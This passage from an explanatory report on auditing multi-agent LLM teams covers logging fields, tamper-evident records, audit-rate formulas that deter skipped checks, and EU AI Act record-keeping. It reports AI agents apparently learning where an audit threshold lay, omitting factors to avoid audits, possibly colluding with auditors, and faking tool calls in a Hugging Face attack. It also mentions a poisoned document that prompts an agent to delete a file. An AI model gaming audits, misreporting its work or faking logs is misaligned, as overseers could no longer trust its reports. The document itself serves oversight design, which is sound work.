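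Wang and colleagues also tried auditing only suspicious answers, those on which two graders disagreed widely. This produced the highest preference rate of any partial audit, 73.1%, but it also audited more answers than planned. Slightly more answers than expected fell just below the audit threshold, so the model may have learned where the threshold was. The evidence for this is weak, because the difference from random audits could be due to chance.

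An audit rule can also discourage agents from reporting what they know. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) compares rules for auditing models' explanations of which factors mattered. When the chance of an audit grew with what a model reported, five language models tended to leave out more of the relevant factors. The effect was strong when the prompt spelled out the incentives and weaker when models had to infer them from feedback over several rounds. In a simulation with a perfectly rational agent, the omissions stopped once every report, whatever its content, had some chance of being audited. A reviewer would have the same reason to stay silent if only its warnings led to audits.

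The auditor also needs an incentive. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) proposes setting the rewards of a solver agent and its auditor together, partly because the two could collude or the auditor could hold back effort. The rewards depend on what the solver did, whether the auditor inspected the work, and whether it caught an error. This treats the auditor as another team member, so someone must be able to verify its checks too.

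## What should be logged, and how much of it audited?

An audit can check only what somebody recorded. In the payment run, the coder follows the researcher's wrong currency rule at step 31, and the reviewer approves the program at step 58 without running it. If each agent came from a different firm and the client discovers the fault a month later, it needs these fields in the trace to work out which firm should pay:

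| Field | Entry in the payment run | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and version | The reviewer's name, model, instructions and tools at step 58 | Which agent approved the program, and can the client still rerun that version? |
| Duties | "Run the program before approving it" | What was the reviewer supposed to do? |
| Exact inputs | The notes as the coder received them | Did the coder misread the notes or copy their mistake? |
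| Tool calls and results | The researcher's request for the documentation, and the page that came back | Was the documentation wrong, or did the researcher misstate it? |
| Hand-offs | Sender, receiver, content and time | Did a corrected version of the notes ever reach the coder? |
| Costs | Tokens and time used, and the budget left | Could the reviewer still afford to run the program? |
| Duties left undone | No run of the program between steps 31 and 58 | Did the reviewer skip a required check? |

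The last row takes extra work because a check that never happened produces no log entry. When the run ends, a program has to compare each agent's duties with its tool calls and add an entry for every duty without a matching call. This works only for duties that require an identifiable tool call, such as "run the program before approving it", and not for duties like "review the code carefully".

Exact inputs matter because the same action can have an innocent or a harmful origin. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes a file, either because the user asked it to or because a poisoned document prompted it. A log of actions alone looks the same in both cases.

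Logging each agent's identity lets an investigator count participants as well as name a culprit. According to METR's August 2026 report on the attack on Hugging Face, about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined in, which nobody could have worked out from the damage alone.

### Recorded, inferred and claimed

Two existing standards cover part of the list. OpenTelemetry, which software engineers use to follow a request through many programs, represents a run as a trace of timed operations called spans. PROV, a 2013 standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, describes how something was produced in terms of entities, activities and agents. Here, the notes are an entity, writing them is an activity, and the researcher is the agent.

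Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey 71 works on tracing in *From Agent Traces to Trust*. They conclude that these standards are useful foundations but miss much of what language-model agents do, such as making claims, reading stored memories and sending messages to one another. Few formats represent all of these.

The survey also classifies links in a trace by how they are known. Software can record directly that the coder opened the notes. Whether the coder would have made the same mistake without them is an inference, which somebody has to test by rerunning the step with different notes. The coder's statement that it relied on the notes is a claim, which Wang and colleagues treat as the weakest kind of link. A model can cite a passage it didn't use, or act on a memory it never mentions.

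So a more detailed log doesn't necessarily help an overseer answer more questions. Recording every token would never show what would have happened with better notes. Wang and colleagues therefore advise an overseer with a limited budget to log each step and spend the rest on the means to replay steps and on agreed rules for the people who judge whether evidence supports a claim. They argue for this design but haven't tested it against the alternative. It does fit the evidence on failure attribution, where seeing an agent's full inputs helped a model find the faulty step.

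### Who writes the log

An agent that keeps its own log can hide that it skipped a check or record a check it never ran, much as some agents in the Hugging Face incident faked tool calls. The software that carries out each tool call should therefore record it in a log that the agent has no permission to write to.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system that works this way. Before contacting an outside service, the system records what the agent is about to do, and it adds the outcome afterwards. If it crashes in between, the outcome stays "unknown" until there is evidence either way, and the system doesn't blindly repeat the action. For an auditor, an "unknown" is much better than a missing entry, which would look as if the agent had skipped a check.

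But an administrator with access to the database can still alter the log, as Zhang acknowledges. That hardly matters to a firm debugging its own agents, but it matters a great deal if the firm could lose money over what the log contains. Wang and colleagues found no system in their survey whose description established that its records were protected against later changes.

A common protection is to include in each entry a short digital fingerprint of the previous one, so that if anyone deletes or reorders entries, the fingerprints no longer match. If the firm gives the client the latest fingerprint after every run, it can't quietly rewrite the log later, and the client learns nothing about the contents. Fingerprints don't make the entries correct, so a fault that the researcher wrote into its notes remains in the log.

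When work passes between firms, both need to agree on the record of each hand-off. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, designed a protocol for billing when a broker passes an agent's calls to a company that runs the model. A dishonest broker could charge twice for one call and leave out another, and the bill would still add up, with every receipt genuine. In the protocol, both parties sign each hand-off and keep a copy, and an auditor matches the hand-offs to the receipts one by one. Together with other parts of the protocol, this added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing per request.

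If the researcher's and coder's firms both signed the notes, neither could later claim that the notes had said something else. But the auditor sees only the hand-offs that somebody submits, so two firms could hide a hand-off if neither submitted it.

Du and colleagues' protocol also handles incomplete evidence sensibly. When a check fails and the records don't single out one party, it reports a "responsibility interval" that includes every party that could have caused the failure. A client could then pursue two firms instead of picking one arbitrarily.

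### The audit rate that removes the gain from shirking

With a reliable log, the overseer can act as the monitor of economic theory without watching every step. Suppose an agent saves c by skipping a check, after subtracting anything it loses when the team does worse. The overseer audits each step with probability p and imposes a penalty F for each skipped check that it finds. If the auditor makes no mistakes, skipping gains the agent c and loses it pF on average, so the gain disappears when

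p ≥ c/F

For c = 0.1 and F = 1, the overseer has to audit at least 10% of steps.

Now let the auditor make mistakes. When it looks at a step, it catches a fraction t of skipped checks and wrongly reports a fraction f of completed checks as skipped. The agent's average payoff is c − ptF if it skips the check and −pfF if it makes it. Skipping brings no gain when

p ≥ c/((t − f)F)

With t = 0.6 and f = 0.2, the required audit rate rises from 10% to 25%. False accusations weaken the deterrent because an agent that may face the penalty anyway has less to lose by skipping. If t and f are equal, the auditor's accusations carry no information, and no audit rate is high enough. If the formula gives more than 100%, auditing every step won't be enough, and the overseer needs a larger penalty or a better auditor.

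For a sense of realistic error rates, She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, tested checkers that examine an agent's action before it happens. On WorkBench, a benchmark of office tasks, an ordinary language-model judge missed 32.4% of the runs in which the agent departed from the user's request, and it interrupted 31.2% of successful runs. Their own checker, which looks for evidence supporting each part of the action, missed 18.7% and interrupted 13.0%. Using these figures as t and f gives:

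| Auditor | t | f | Audit rate needed if c = 0.1 and F = 1 | Completed checks that still lead to a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 10% | 0% |
| Example above | 0.6 | 0.2 | 25% | 5% |
| Ordinary judge | 0.676 | 0.312 | about 27% | 8.6% |
| Evidence-based checker | 0.813 | 0.130 | about 15% | 1.9% |

The last two rows are only illustrations. These checkers looked for actions the user hadn't wanted, which may be easier or harder to spot than a missing test. Also, an interruption in a successful run isn't always a mistake.

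The last column matters as much as the audit rate. With the example auditor, an agent that makes all of its 20 checks still has a 64% chance of at least one false accusation. An overseer that replaced agents after a single accusation would soon replace most of the agents that do their work.

Adding a second auditor can reduce wrongful penalties. Suppose the overseer penalises an agent only if a second auditor agrees with the first, and that the two have the same error rates but make errors independently. Then t drops to 0.36 and f to 0.04. The audit rate rises from 25% to about 31%, but completed checks lead to a penalty 1.25% of the time instead of 5%. Using two copies of the same model would probably help less, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

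To use the formula, the overseer has to measure t and f. It can measure t by removing some checks from test runs and seeing how many of the removals the auditor notices, and f by giving the auditor complete runs and seeing how many it wrongly flags. These tests also show whether the auditor is doing its job.

### What counts as a penalty

A developer can penalise an agent by lowering its training reward. An overseer can give the agent less work, replace it, or charge its vendor. These penalties differ in whose behaviour they can change.

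A lower training reward affects the model directly. However, the audit probability p and the fine F are less interchangeable in training than the formula implies, since rare audits with heavy fines had little effect in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*.

Giving the agent less work deters shirking only if its training or prompt makes it try to get more work. Otherwise, the loss falls on the vendor. The vendor might respond to that loss, or to a direct charge, by retraining the model or allowing it more tokens for checks. It might also raise its price. The vendor can't pay more than it has, which limits F.

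Replacement removes a poor agent, but it can happen only once, while the formula assumes a separate penalty for every skipped check. Suppose an agent has 20 checks to make, and after the job is over a perfect auditor has a 10% chance of auditing each one. An agent that skips all 20 saves 2 and has an 88% chance of losing 1, so it is better off skipping everything, even though 10% would be the right audit rate if the penalties added up.

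If neither the agent nor anyone who can change it responds to the penalty, F is effectively zero and no audit rate will deter shirking. This is true of a model that has fixed weights and is given no information about audits, if its vendor bears no loss either. The formula also doesn't apply to a reviewer that can't find the fault or that trusts the coder too much, since neither is skipping work to save c. An overseer can test for a response by raising the audit rate or the penalty and seeing whether the agent skips fewer checks.

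Even when audits don't deter shirking, they can be worthwhile because they find faults in time to fix them. Suppose 2% of steps contain a fault that would cost the client $500, and an audit catches 60% of these faults. Auditing a step then saves $6 on average, so it is worth doing if it costs less than that, including time wasted on false alarms. Without deterrence, auditing a random quarter of the steps brings only a quarter of the benefit of auditing them all. If the agent responds to penalties, auditing that many might prevent nearly all the shirking.

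### Which steps to audit

Suppose the payment team does 100 jobs of 60 steps each, with three hand-offs per job: from researcher to coder, from coder to reviewer, and from reviewer to client. Thirty-five of the jobs fail. If a person needs two minutes to review a step, the options compare as follows:

| What the overseer audits | Steps reviewed, out of 6,000 | Reviewers' time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
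| Every step | 6,000 | 200 hours | Cost |
| A random 25% of steps | 1,500 | 50 hours | Misses most individual faults |
| A random 10% of steps | 600 | 20 hours | Deters only if the auditor is nearly perfect or the penalty is larger |
| Hand-offs only | 300 | 10 hours | Misses skipped work that leaves the delivered product looking normal |
| Every step of failed runs | 2,100 | 70 hours | Misses skipped checks that happened to do no harm |

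Random audits are the only partial option in the table that gives every step the same chance of review. The overseer should choose the steps after the agents have finished them, so that no agent knows in advance which ones will be reviewed. A random sample also lets the overseer estimate how common shirking is. If agents skip 5% of checks, a sample of 600 would estimate that rate to within about two percentage points.

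The audit rate can vary by step. With a perfect auditor and F = 1, a check that the agent would save 0.02 by skipping needs only a 2% audit rate, while one it would save 0.3 by skipping needs 30%. Auditing laborious checks more often than trivial ones therefore gives the same deterrence in fewer hours than a uniform rate. In the payment run, the reviewer's test of the program would need a high rate, because running the program takes far more work than approving it.

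Auditing hand-offs takes few resources, and it suits a team from several firms because hand-offs are where responsibility passes from one firm to the next. It would expose notes that contradict the documentation. It would also show that the reviewer hadn't run the test, if the reviewer had to attach results recorded by the testing software. But if agents learn that only hand-offs are audited, they may shift their effort to whatever the hand-offs show.

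Auditing only failed runs deters shirking least in teams that seldom fail, because an agent that skips its check can be caught only if the run fails. Suppose each of three agents gets its step right 90% of the time with a check and 80% without. If one agent skips its check and the other two don't, the run fails 35.2% of the time, and a perfect auditor would catch the agent often enough for a penalty of 1 to deter it. If the team's runs failed only 5% of the time even when an agent skipped its check, the penalty would have to be at least 2.

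An overseer that audits only failed runs has no successful runs for comparison, so it can't tell whether a skipped test is linked to the failures. A reasonable compromise is to examine every serious failure and a random sample of all runs.

### Storage, delay and privacy

The overseer can record far more than it audits, because text takes little space to store. The 140 million tokens from Carlini's compiler project would fit in less than a gigabyte. Saving the exact input to each step can take much more space, since an agent usually rereads the earlier conversation every time. If each of 60 steps adds 1,000 tokens, saving the full inputs takes about thirty times as much space as saving each addition once. The overseer can avoid this by storing each piece of text once and referring to it in later entries.

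How much an audit delays the agents depends on when it happens. An audit after the run doesn't slow them down, but it can't stop a payment that has already gone out. Checking before an action adds a wait to every step it covers, so it makes the most sense for steps that nobody can undo. Some of the work of proving what happened can also wait. In a test by Du and colleagues with eight calls, postponing the mathematical proofs until an audit cut the protocol's time during the run from 1.20 seconds to under 9 milliseconds.

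Privacy problems are harder to solve with engineering. A full trace may contain passwords, customers' data and confidential documents, and every extra copy is another place they can leak from. Wang and colleagues recommend collecting less, encrypting what remains, limiting who can read it and deleting it after a set period. They also point out that redaction can remove the material an auditor needs. A firm can use fingerprints to show that it hasn't changed a redacted entry, but the auditor still has to read the notes to tell whether the coder received the right ones.

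### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires record-keeping for "high-risk" systems, which include those for certain listed uses, such as recruitment, and safety components of certain regulated products. A team that writes an ordinary payment program would probably fall outside these groups.

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must cover events relevant to identifying risks, monitoring the system after its release and monitoring its operation. The required detail depends on the system's purpose. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for certain biometric systems. The list includes when each use began and ended, and which people verified the results.

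Article 19, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the system's provider to keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use the system. They must also keep logs for at least six months, according to a company compliance guide, BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, sets the following dates for all three articles:

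| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |

These duties generally apply to a system already in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

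Article 12's logging duty applies to the system. The article doesn't mention the agents inside it, so it doesn't explicitly require a separate record for each one. A provider could argue that a log of the team's inputs, outputs and errors is enough. A regulator could reply that identifying risks in a team of agents requires knowing which agent did what. The Omnibus mentions agentic AI in a list of technology codes for the bodies that assess whether systems comply, but this adds no logging duty.

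*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) supports the stricter reading for high-risk work that people and AI systems do together. It argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors don't satisfy Article 12, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or people not exercising oversight. The same reasoning would extend to hand-offs between agents, but the paper's argument is academic and doesn't bind a court.

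The rule covers only logs under a provider's control, which is another problem for teams from several firms. If each firm controls only its own agent's records, each could keep them for six months and still leave the client without a record that connects the researcher's notes to the coder's mistake. A client who wants that record should require it in the contract, along with the right to audit it and a retention period long enough for faults to be discovered.
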